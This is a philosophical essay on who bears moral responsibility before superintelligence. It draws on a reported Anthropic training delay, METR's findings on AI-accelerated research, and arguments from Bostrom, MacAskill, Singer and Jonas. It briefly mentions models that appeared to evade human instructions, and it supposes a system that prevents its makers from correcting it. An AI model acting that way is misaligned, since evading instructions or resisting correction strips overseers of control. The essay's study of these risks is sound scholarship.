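# Collective Moral Responsibility in the Period Before Superintelligence

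## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody is known to have built one, but many researchers and company leaders say that one may arrive within years and that what people do before then will matter unusually much. If they might be right, researchers, companies and citizens face the moral question of what each of them owes in the meantime and what they owe together. Philosophers study such questions under the name of collective responsibility. They developed most of their ideas by thinking about wars, pollution and poverty, so the terms need some care when applied to AI.

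### A delayed training run

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company had delayed training its next AI model. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is a frontier company, one of the few that train the most capable models of their day. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), the company moved the start of pretraining, the initial training stage, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety progress by then. He called the six-week delay "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

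Anthropic could instead have begun in November as planned, cancelled the run, or trained the model and kept it from the public. Keeping a model in-house does not settle the moral question, because a company can lose control of a system it never sells. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an article for the news site Axios, quotes an Anthropic spokesperson on this point: "Our responsibility starts in training". *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*, in The Straits Times, reports that the company used the delay to move staff to security and monitoring and to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

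A researcher at Anthropic could not have made this decision alone. She could argue for or against it inside the company, move from capabilities work to safety work, refuse a task, resign, or talk to a journalist, as some evidently did. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at Anthropic and its competitor OpenAI, and found disagreement about whether to train new models at all. Some insiders thought researchers could work out how to control the most advanced models, while others wanted the companies to stop.

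Citizens cannot take part in that meeting and must act mainly through elected representatives. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too* reports that, after the Axios article, Representative Greg Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to delay action until the next year. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* mentions a congresswoman's call for a ban on superintelligence and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal of a 20-year prison term for anyone who develops it. An American voter can press for such a law, or against it if she thinks the danger exaggerated or the benefits too great to give up, but someone in a country without a frontier company has fewer options.

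### Superintelligence and the final period

Part of the stated purpose of the delay was to improve alignment, which means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. Alignment becomes harder to check if AI systems take over building their successors. This process, in which AI systems build more capable systems that then do the same, is called recursive self-improvement. The Greek daily Ta Nea, in *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), traced the idea to the mathematician Irving John Good, who asked in 1965 what would happen if a machine became good enough at designing machines to speed up its own development. In popular culture, the idea became a program that rewrites its own mind overnight. Engineers now mean something more mundane, the use of AI to automate research tasks such as writing software, choosing training data, running experiments and finding errors.

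AI can contribute to its own development to different degrees. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei distinguishes using AI as an aid in development from full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds its successor with no human taking part. He said in November 2026 that models could not yet improve themselves fully but might be able to in the near future. The use of AI as an aid was already well under way. The nonprofit METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers credited much of the gain to help from AI.

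Amodei's answer is pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without permanently stopping development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he justifies this by claiming that AI has reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey". To make that claim, one needs a rough idea of how far along AI development is, and this raises a difficulty that recurs throughout the subject.

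The final period is the stretch of time just before superintelligence arrives, so whether a given year belongs to it depends on when that happens. If superintelligence arrives in 2030, the winter of 2026 was plausibly part of the final period, and the postponement of one training run may have been among its more important events. If progress stalls and superintelligence arrives in 2090 or never, that winter was an ordinary one. People in December 2026 have the same evidence in both cases. They can assign probabilities, and some insiders at frontier companies can do so better than outsiders because they have seen unreleased models. But even the best-informed insider cannot be sure, because the answer depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

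This kind of uncertainty does not by itself cancel a duty. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the driver should stop, not merely slow down, precisely because the driver has no idea where the edge is. The comparison fits the ignorance better than the consequences of stopping, because the driver loses little, whereas Amodei believes that a halt would forgo great benefits in medicine and might let authoritarian states build AI first. Some people go further and say that the final period has begun or is near, that it is short and decisive, and that it therefore places unusual demands on everyone now. They often call this period "crunch time", a phrase from the last chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*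 (2014).

### Responsibility before and after the fact

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several everyday uses of the word "responsibility", including holding one another to account, marking out a person's sphere of responsibility, and judging whether someone is responsible enough for a role. The distinction that matters most here is whether responsibility concerns the past or the future.

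Backward-looking responsibility means being open to blame or praise for what has already happened. *Foundations and Consequences of Collective Moral Responsibility* (Gilbert 2011) examines this sense of the term. Its epigraph, a remark about firing on insurgents in Crete and blockading Greece, begins "We are doing a very wicked thing". Much of the philosophical difficulty already arises here, because the remark's writer blames a collective that he or she belongs to and need not have fired a shot.

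Forward-looking responsibility is an obligation to ensure that something happens or does not happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) distinguishes it from a plain obligation, which requires a particular act, because someone with a responsibility must use judgment about how to achieve an outcome. For example, a company responsible for keeping its models under control may do so by delaying a training run, hiring more security staff, or using a method nobody has thought of yet.

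The two senses also have different requirements. To blame a company for a harm, one must show that it contributed to the harm and, on most accounts, that it was at fault. To give it a forward-looking responsibility, one must show that it can do something about the matter and give some reason why it, and not someone else, should. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, cited on this in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that whoever caused a problem may be in no position to remedy it. The senses are connected, since people can deserve blame for neglecting a responsibility they had. For superintelligence the forward-looking sense matters more, because if the gravest warnings are correct, blame would come too late to be of much use.

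Moral responsibility is also distinct from legal responsibility, which depends on the statutes and court decisions of a particular place. Anthropic presented its delay as voluntary, so any duty it had to wait was a moral one. The proposal for a prison term would turn a moral claim into a criminal prohibition. Civil liability falls between the two. Amodei's November essay says AI companies should be liable for harms they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even when they have complied with every AI statute. The blogger thezvi quotes and endorses this passage in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Both men add that liability is not enough. One reason is that a court awards damages after the harm, and no company could pay for a catastrophe whose damages exceed what the company is worth. This is a case for rules that apply before a training run begins, which would turn a forward-looking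 moral duty into a legal one.

### Three meanings of "we are responsible"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that "We must slow the pace" at which "we" improve AI models. Anthropic and its competitors improve AI models, but the governments whose help he wants and most of his readers do not. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written within days, Karpf (2026) took up the ambiguity of "we" and asked who should do the pacing and whether anyone should let the AI industry police itself. He noted that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei proposed to slow.

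A sentence such as "we are responsible for a safe transition to superintelligence" can make any of the following claims.

It can mean that each person has a duty. For example, each engineer ought to report a failed safety test whether or not her colleagues do. "We" is then shorthand for a list of individuals, and one can check the claim for each of them separately.

Collective moral responsibility can mean that an organised group has a duty. A company or a state has a procedure for making decisions and people with authority to carry them out. Philosophers who accept that such bodies can bear duties of their own call them group agents. For example, Anthropic can postpone pretraining until January, but no employee can do so alone, not even the chief executive, unless the company's procedures give him that power. A duty to postpone would remain Anthropic's even if half the staff left and were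 replaced.

It can also mean that people who belong to no common organisation have a duty together that none of them has alone. *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (Ludwig, 2019) opens with global warming, which we cause and could stop only together. The worldwide AI industry resembles this more than it resembles a company, because it has no board that could vote to slow down. When many people contribute to an outcome and none controls it, it is difficult to hold any of them responsible, which ethicists call the problem of many hands.

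Inferring one of these claims from another without further argument is a mistake. If humanity ought to slow the development of AI, it does not follow that each human being ought to slow it, since most have no means of doing so. Nor does it follow that Anthropic ought to stop while others carry on, because whether it should depends on what the others would then do. It is just as tempting to infer that a group acted well because each member did, but every employee of every frontier company might do her own job conscientiously while the industry as a whole moved too fast. Critics of collective responsibility have long feared that it lets individuals escape blame, which is easy when "we" is used without specifying who is meant.

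### Ability and influence

Philosophers generally accept some version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", meaning that a person has a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. A junior engineer who has no power to halt a training run therefore has no duty to halt it, though she may well have a duty to object, because she is able to do that. The more a person or body can affect what happens, the more responsibilities it could have, so the board of a frontier company could have far more than a voter.

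Anthropic's ability to delay does not prove that it ought to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats capacity as one consideration in assigning forward-looking responsibility, along with the project's value relative to others competing for the same effort, and fairness among those who might carry it out. Citizenship may be a further ground. The political scientist Neta Crawford, whose work appears in the encyclopedia, argues that ordinary citizens of a democracy have a responsibility to take part in decisions about their government's wars and to protest against unjust ones. Although each citizen has little influence over a war, the duty comes from their standing as citizens and requires only what a citizen can do. Whether it extends to AI is debatable, since private companies do most of the building.

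The word "can" needs to be defined as carefully as "we". Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible", yet he also says that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI could be built safely. Both statements can be true because they concern different agents. Anthropic can stop its own work, but a halt by everyone may be infeasible, and no single agent has the power to bring one about. A company that would lose customers by waiting is still able to wait, although the hardship can weaken its duty to do so.

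Ability can also change. People who cannot act together today may be able to set up a body that would let them, and some philosophers ask whether they then have a duty to create it. For the AI industry, such a body might be a regulator or a treaty organisation. Because duty is linked to influence, anyone who tells the public that it shares responsibility for superintelligence should be ready to give the public some say over it.

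### What evidence can settle

No set of facts establishes a duty without a moral premise. A simple argument for Anthropic's delay has three premises: anyone who can greatly reduce a grave danger by making a bearable sacrifice ought to do so, the delay greatly reduces a grave danger, and the sacrifice is bearable for Anthropic. It concludes that Anthropic ought to delay. Measurement can't confirm the first premise, so philosophers have to test it by looking for cases in which it gives the wrong answer and for rival principles that do better. The other two premises are factual, and the argument fails if either is false.

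Along with the delay, Anthropic adopted a waiting period: for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for a law. Häggström, who finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate, supposes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six of the length Amodei recommends would total 360 to 540. Someone who accepts both a duty to slow down and the assumption of six generations still has to ask whether 84 days would be enough for safety researchers to accomplish anything, which is a question about alignment research that moral philosophy can't answer.

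Other kinds of evidence bear on other parts of the argument. Mathematical models of competition predict what rivals would do if one company waited, given assumptions about what those rivals want and know. Experiments can test whether people behave that way when a group faces a shared loss, though the sums of money are small and the participants are usually strangers. Historical cases, such as those of scientists who worked on earlier dangerous technologies, show that some forms of restraint were possible at least once, under conditions that may not recur. Surveys and interviews record whom people hold responsible. They cannot show that people are right, but a duty that almost nobody recognises will be hard to put into practice. Public statements show whom a speaker addresses and what the speaker commits to.

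The best way to check a company's claim that it cannot do something is to look at what companies have done. By postponing its training run, Anthropic showed that a leading company can wait a few weeks. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9 per cent higher on the day of the announcement, though one day's trading is weak evidence of what investors will tolerate. Ta Nea, citing a comment by Reuters, took the gap between the 14 days adopted and the 60 to 90 recommended as a sign of investors' pressure on AI companies to release profitable models. A year's delay would be a much harder test of whether a company can withstand that pressure.

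## Whether this is a short and decisive period

A year's delay would be easier to justify if superintelligence were two years away than if it were forty, and easier still if what people did in those two years determined how it turned out. People who call the present "crunch time" claim that the period before superintelligence is both short and decisive. The term comes from Bostrom's 2014 book, but the argument he used it for needs fewer assumptions than the one people make now.

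### Bostrom's last chapter

In the last chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asks what anyone should do when the future of AI is so uncertain. He begins with the value of discoveries. According to *Superintelligence 29*, the researcher Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group, he thinks of a discovery as making information arrive earlier. If a mathematician proves a theorem in 2014 that someone else would have proved in 2040, her achievement is worth as much as the world's use of the theorem during those 26 years.

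Bostrom thinks there is little use in answering many questions in mathematics and philosophy now, because little depends on the answers in the meantime and later people or machines will probably be better equipped to find them. Questions about AI safety are different because an answer that comes after superintelligence may come too late to help. He therefore wants able people to postpone questions that can wait and work on the urgent ones. He quotes a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, shows that its winner was capable of important work but did not do it.

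Bostrom then proposes two tests for choosing among the urgent projects. A project should be robustly good, meaning it does good in many possible futures and on many moral views. It should also be responsive to effort, so that an extra researcher or an extra million dollars makes a noticeable difference. The first test matters because it is easy in this field to be wrong about whether a project helps at all. A technique that makes models easier to control may also make them more useful, and so bring superintelligence closer. Bostrom uses the term "crucial consideration" for an idea that could overturn a plan in this way. He thinks that looking for such ideas passes both tests, and so does building a group of careful people and donors who can respond when someone finds one.

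One reader in Grace's group objected to the first test. Suppose project A has a 60 per cent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 per cent chance of doing 5 units of harm, while project B is certain to do 3 units of good. A's expected value is 4, so someone who wants to do the most good should choose A, and preferring B looks like just a dislike of uncertainty. The same reader suggested a repair based on people's tendency to overrate the benefits of their own projects and underrate the harms. If A's real chance of success is 50 per cent, its expected value falls to 2.5 and B is better. The repair applies especially to anyone who profits from A.

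The chapter ends with an image of humanity as a crowd of children holding a bomb. A single child could put the bomb down and fetch an adult, but these children each have a trigger, and there is no adult. Bostrom recommended a bitter determination to be as competent as possible. He wrote that nobody knew when the explosion would come and that humanity would not be ready for a long time. He considered safety research urgent because it has to succeed before superintelligence arrives, whether that is in 2030 or 2080.

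### The argument in four premises

People who now say it is crunch time usually rely on four premises: superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, its outcome will be hard to reverse, what people do now can change that outcome, and present efforts fall short of what the danger requires. If all four are true, people have an unusual chance to prevent a grave harm and are not taking it.

The four premises can each be plausible and still be unlikely to all be true. Someone who gives the first premise a probability of 70 per cent, and each later one 70 per cent if the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about 24 per cent. That could still be enough to act on, since people insure their houses against far less likely events, but it is far from certainty that the decisive years have begun.

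The case for irreversibility is that a system more capable than its makers could prevent them from correcting it, or that a small group in control of such a system could keep power indefinitely. In *Superintelligence*, a review that shares its title with Bostrom's book, Goertzel (2015) accepted that such arguments have some logical foundation. But Goertzel, who was himself trying to build human-level AI, complained that Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky showed only that terrible outcomes were possible, then discussed them as though they were likely. He also thought that they mistook the dangers of one design, a machine that maximises a reward, for dangers of AI in general. Both complaints are reasons to think a permanent catastrophe less likely, but neither shows that it is impossible. Goertzel himself explained that Bostrom's worry is still justified even if those who expect human-level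 AI soon have only a 1 per cent chance of being right, provided that the later steps are likely.

The best-known objection to the third premise came from Andrew Ng, who was chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu around the time of Bostrom's book. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. Mars might one day be crowded and polluted, he argued, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. Part of his evidence was that translation programs had been trained on more parallel English and Chinese text than any human could read, and still translated far worse than humans. That evidence is now out of date. His underlying point was stronger, because researchers can't fix a machine whose workings nobody can yet describe.

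A member of Grace's group who found Ng partly reasonable pointed out that overcrowding on Mars would be plain to see long before it became a disaster, whereas safety research might become possible without anyone noticing, or only when it was too late to help. The first worry no longer applied by 2026. Researchers can now study the systems that concern them, and ABC News mentions recent examples of models that appeared to evade human instructions. The second worry remains, because a new research programme might not have time to produce anything if superintelligence were only months away. A nearer date therefore does not always make present action more valuable.

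The fourth premise is the hardest to measure. How much safety work is enough depends on how hard alignment is, and if it is hard, even an enormous effort might fail. Outsiders also don't know how large the current effort is. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Amodei's case for pacing depends on the premise, because safety work needs to catch up only if it is behind.

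### The most influential time

Some philosophers doubt the conclusion before they look at any evidence about AI. Their dispute starts from a remark by the moral philosopher Derek Parfit in the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011) that we live during the hinge of history. Parfit thought that people would soon be able to transform themselves and their successors as well as their surroundings, and that if they acted wisely over the next few centuries, humanity would survive its most dangerous and decisive period. Because he was writing about a period of centuries, someone could agree with him entirely and still deny that the next five years matter more than the fifty after them.

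William MacAskill, another philosopher at Oxford, challenged the idea in a 2019 essay that he later reworked as *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?*. He measures a time's influence by how much more good a person who cares about the long-term future can do with the same resources then than at other times. His main argument is that if humanity has a long future, our time is one of a great many. Before considering specific evidence, we should think it no more likely than any other to be the most influential, so the prior probability that it is must be tiny. MacAskill thought the evidence for our time's importance was too weak to overcome this low prior.

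Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities, shows how strong the evidence would have to be. The odds after seeing the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose humanity lasts 10,000 centuries in total. The prior odds that this century is the most influential are then 1 to 9,999. A likelihood ratio of 100 raises the odds to about 1 to 100, a probability of about 1 per cent. A probability of 10 per cent requires a ratio of 1,111, and 50 per cent requires 9,999.

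Ratios of that size are common in daily life. Anyone who reads an eight-digit telephone number on a business card is right to believe it, even though its prior probability was one in a hundred million, because cards seldom carry wrong numbers. But people in ordinary centuries may also see signs that theirs is special. If even one ordinary century in a hundred would produce evidence as impressive as ours, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 100, however well the evidence fits the hypothesis. Many past generations expected the end of the world. To answer MacAskill on his own terms, one has to show that the signs of approaching superintelligence differ in kind from the signs those generations saw.

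Another answer is to reject his prior. We need not treat ourselves as random members of all humanity, because we already know that we live early, not long after people first acquired weapons that could destroy their civilisation. The early centuries might well be the most influential, because extinction or a permanent world government would leave later people with little to decide. Suppose we assign a probability of 50 per cent to the most influential century being one of the first 20 after people acquire such powers, and spread it evenly among them. This century then starts with a probability of 2.5 per cent, and the same evidence, with its ratio of 100, raises it to about 72 per cent. The two calculations differ only in the prior, and measuring AI progress cannot settle which prior is right.

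Andreas Mogensen, in *The Hinge of History Hypothesis: Reply to MacAskill*, criticised both the argument from priors and the argument that influence has so far grown with knowledge and may keep growing. He also found MacAskill's definition of influence ambiguous in ways that matter. This last criticism bears on duties because the definition suits a philanthropist deciding whether to spend her money now or invest it for later. A safety researcher can't save her working hours for a later century. She needs to know only whether she can do a great deal of good now without an unbearable sacrifice, and that could be true even if other centuries are more influential. MacAskill himself argued in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), written with Fin Moorhouse, that people should start preparing for very rapid AI-driven change.

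### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence that superintelligence might come soon is METR's study of Anthropic. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and included about fifteen interviews. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. METR found that the score of the company's best models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

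METR's uncertainty went beyond the interval. It said that a true figure near 1.3 or near 3 would not surprise it. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, as Bot Mutiny notes, and adding the models of all other developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure is lower either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or because its competitors tune their models more closely to the tests. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, add that the speed-up may be confined to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to "messy" work that is harder to define.

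The cause of the acceleration matters as much as its size, because a gain that came from buying more computers would be little evidence of recursive self-improvement. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's researchers guessed that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of it, but stressed how uncertain the guess was. If Anthropic moves at twice its old speed and four fifths of the increase comes from AI, it would move at about 1.2 times its old speed without that help. METR also found that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

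Anthropic's employees gave far higher figures. In informal polls on the company's messaging system, they estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and because one person working faster does not speed up the company by the same amount. The second reason can explain the gap between these figures and the lower ones. Suppose a researcher spends half her time on tasks that AI makes 12 times faster, and the other half on meetings, judgment and waiting for experiments, where AI makes no difference. She now finishes a week's work in 54 per cent of a week, which makes her 1.85 times as productive. Until AI speeds up the other half too, she cannot become more than twice as productive.

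Other measures of AI-assisted research need similar discounts. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Tom's Hardware reports on a recurring internal test in which each new model tries to speed up training code. Claude Opus 4 made the code roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview, then unreleased, made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Nobody outside the company had audited these figures, which came out days after it filed to sell shares. Before METR's study, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted the company's suggestion of a fourfold gain. Read literally, a gain that large would be worth as much as having each technical employee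 do four hours of work every hour.

Progress across the industry also seems to have sped up, though perhaps for a different reason. Epoch AI, a research institute, fitted several curves to four measures of capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Two straight lines joined at a bend predicted the data best, and the institute linked the bend to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. One good idea could cause a single bend like this, whereas recursive self-improvement would make the curve keep steepening. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary from early 2026, discusses the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take a person. That length had doubled every seven months on METR's old estimate and was doubling about every three and a half months in the newer data, roughly a tenfold increase each year.

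None of these rates is enough to date the arrival of superintelligence, since nobody knows how far away it is or whether a test score measures that distance. Suppose, for illustration, that it were ten years away at Anthropic's old pace. It would take 7.7 years at a steady 1.3 times that pace, 5 years at twice the pace, and 3.3 years at three times. If the pace doubled now and doubled again every year, it would take two and a half years. Whether acceleration causes further acceleration matters more than whether the present multiple is 1.5 or 2.5. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of ideas, computing power or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the study.

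### Who can check the evidence

Readers of METR's findings have to take much of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a good reason if the danger is real, though a company would also give it to protect a trade secret.

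Public information in the summer made the pace look slower than it was. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and the company considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early-warning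 threshold.

### Forecasts of the date

Some forecasters changed their estimates substantially after METR's findings. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who studies AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026. Thezvi says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The writer Benjamin Todd is more cautious. In the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he thought it was too early to tell whether an acceleration had begun. By November, he was extrapolating Anthropic's internal data to nearly full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027, an outcome he called plausible.

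That is close to *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. thezvi judges that the measured speed-up is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule.

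Forecasts like these assume that automated research will speed up all later progress. Someone who expects automated research to run into obstacles will give much later dates. Forecasters may also be predicting different milestones, since a system could automate AI research and still be worse than a good professional at law or psychotherapy.

Cautious forecasters have been badly wrong about AI before. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier questions) gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI experts gave it 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason not to dismiss the early dates, though an error about competition mathematics does not show that caution about superintelligence is wrong too.

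### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that forecasters should focus on a date for superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. A laboratory may invent a new method quickly, but others have to turn it into products, and hospitals, courts and factories then have to reorganise around it. They argue that there are limits to how fast each stage can go, and that safety rules make the last stage especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's surroundings. A very capable system has little power until people connect it to things that matter, and people can choose how to do that.

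On this view, the second premise of the crunch-time argument fails along with the first. Slow adoption gives people time to notice and correct errors, as they did with cars and aircraft. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means making institutions able to withstand failures and attacks from any source. They oppose confining advanced AI to a few trusted companies because that would concentrate power and leave everyone dependent on a single line of defence.

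*AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that governments should not base policy on forecasts of human extinction from AI because the forecasts express no special knowledge. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics. Forecasters of extinction from AI have neither past cases nor a theory from which to calculate the risk, so they rely on personal judgment. Good judgment about elections does not carry over to an event that no one has ever observed. In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 per cent, and long discussion did little to narrow the gap.

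Narayanan and Kapoor are right that probability estimates of AI risk deserve little trust, but this applies to low estimates as much as to high ones. A government with no reliable probability still has to decide whether to require tests before a training run, and deciding not to also assumes something about how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that resilience is worth having on almost any estimate. That argument applies Bostrom's test of robustness to a different list of projects.

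METR's study casts more doubt on the claim that adoption is slow. A frontier company that uses its newest model to build the next one doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to reorganise, so the time between invention and use can shrink to days. Defenders of the normal-technology view can reply that the measured gains concern well-specified tasks, that people still direct the research, and that a better model in a laboratory has not yet changed anything outside it. This reply becomes weaker as AI takes over the tasks that now slow researchers down, and it would fail if a system could do great harm before anyone released it.

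### Duties without a date

People who must act before this dispute is settled can consider how long their preparations take. Suppose a treaty on training runs takes six years to negotiate, and someone puts the chance of superintelligence at 15 per cent within six years and 50 per cent within twenty. If governments begin now, there is a 15 per cent chance that superintelligence arrives before the treaty is in force. If they wait four years for better evidence, the treaty will not be ready for ten years, and they also risk superintelligence arriving between the sixth year and the tenth. Slow preparations therefore have to start while the date is still in doubt. A company that can postpone a training run within a week has less reason to decide years in advance, provided it will recognise when to do so.

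As a compromise, one member of Grace's group proposed that researchers who shared Ng's doubts could carry on with other work but commit to changing course once AI passed a stated test. Company thresholds apply the same idea, and the dispute over Anthropic's July models shows how it can go wrong. Anthropic's own employees measured whether the models had crossed a threshold meant to restrain the company, and outsiders learned months later that they might already have done so. Anyone who accepts a duty that begins at a threshold therefore also has a duty now to set the threshold low enough to allow for error and to let someone else do the measuring.

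Uncertainty about the date also limits what anyone can ask of individuals. A researcher who believes that superintelligence is two years away may reasonably give up holidays, savings or a safer career until then. If it is twenty-five years away, she can't keep that up, and a field that expected it of her would lose her long before the work was done. The harms of delay, such as later medical treatments, also grow with each year. People can report failed safety tests and answer evaluators honestly for decades without much sacrifice, so they can have a duty to do both without first deciding whether crunch time has begun.

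## Whether an emergency changes what people owe

If the period before superintelligence is short and decisive, that could change what people owe in two ways. It could require more of them, as a fire requires a passer-by to call for help. It could also permit acts that are normally wrong, as a fire permits the passer-by to break a neighbour's window to reach a trapped child. Such a permission needs a stronger justification than a requirement does, because the permitted act harms someone else.

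### The duty of rescue

Singer (1972) wrote *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, which contains the best-known argument for demanding duties to strangers, during a famine among refugees in East Bengal. He argued that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. For example, someone who walks past a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in and save the child, even though her clothes will get muddy. Singer also offered a weaker principle, on which we must prevent something very bad whenever we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. This principle still requires her to wade in, because clean clothes are not morally significant, but it might not require a researcher to sacrifice her career.

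Neither principle makes an exception for people who could leave the rescue to others. Singer points out that the child needs help just as much when other adults are standing around the pond doing nothing. An engineer who has seen a failed safety test therefore can't excuse her silence by pointing to colleagues who saw it too. If the worst she faces for reporting the test is an awkward meeting, her situation is close to that of an adult at the pond.

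Other cases are less like that of the drowning child. The passer-by can see that the child is drowning and that wading in will help, but a researcher who resigns from a frontier AI company doesn't know whether a catastrophe was coming or whether her resignation made it any less likely. She can multiply the good she might do by its probability, but people disagree about that probability.

Singer thought the same moral principles apply in an emergency as at any other time. He wrote that nothing about the Bengal famine was unique except its magnitude, and that people were dying of malnutrition in many places without any special emergency. If he is right, a short and decisive period would make some acts far more useful, and so turn them into duties, but the underlying principle would not change.

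### Jonas and people not yet born

Singer's child is alive and in sight, but most of the people whom human extinction would affect do not exist yet. The philosopher Hans Jonas made them central to *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). He thought older ethics dealt with neighbours and contemporaries and was no longer adequate for modern technology. Unborn people can't claim rights or offer anything in return, so Jonas did not base our duties to them on an agreement. He modelled these duties on a parent's responsibility for a newborn, who can't bargain either. For Jonas, the main duty is to ensure that human beings continue to exist and to live recognisably human lives.

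This duty limits what people may gamble. Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith* quotes Jonas's rule that nobody may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". Jonas accepted that almost every action puts someone else's interests at some risk, but he ruled out staking everything that everyone has.

He added a rule that when a powerful technology could turn out very well or very badly and nobody can calculate the odds, the bad forecast should count for more. He argued that evolution proceeds in small steps and can continue despite its mistakes, while a mistake in a large technological venture may leave nobody to correct it. He called his method a "heuristics of fear" because we discover what we want to protect partly by imagining its loss.

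Jonas's rule can forbid what Singer's principle would allow. Suppose the directors of a frontier AI company put the chance of a permanent catastrophe at 2 per cent and expect enormous benefits otherwise. Singer would have them weigh the benefits against the danger, while Jonas would forbid the gamble however large the benefits.

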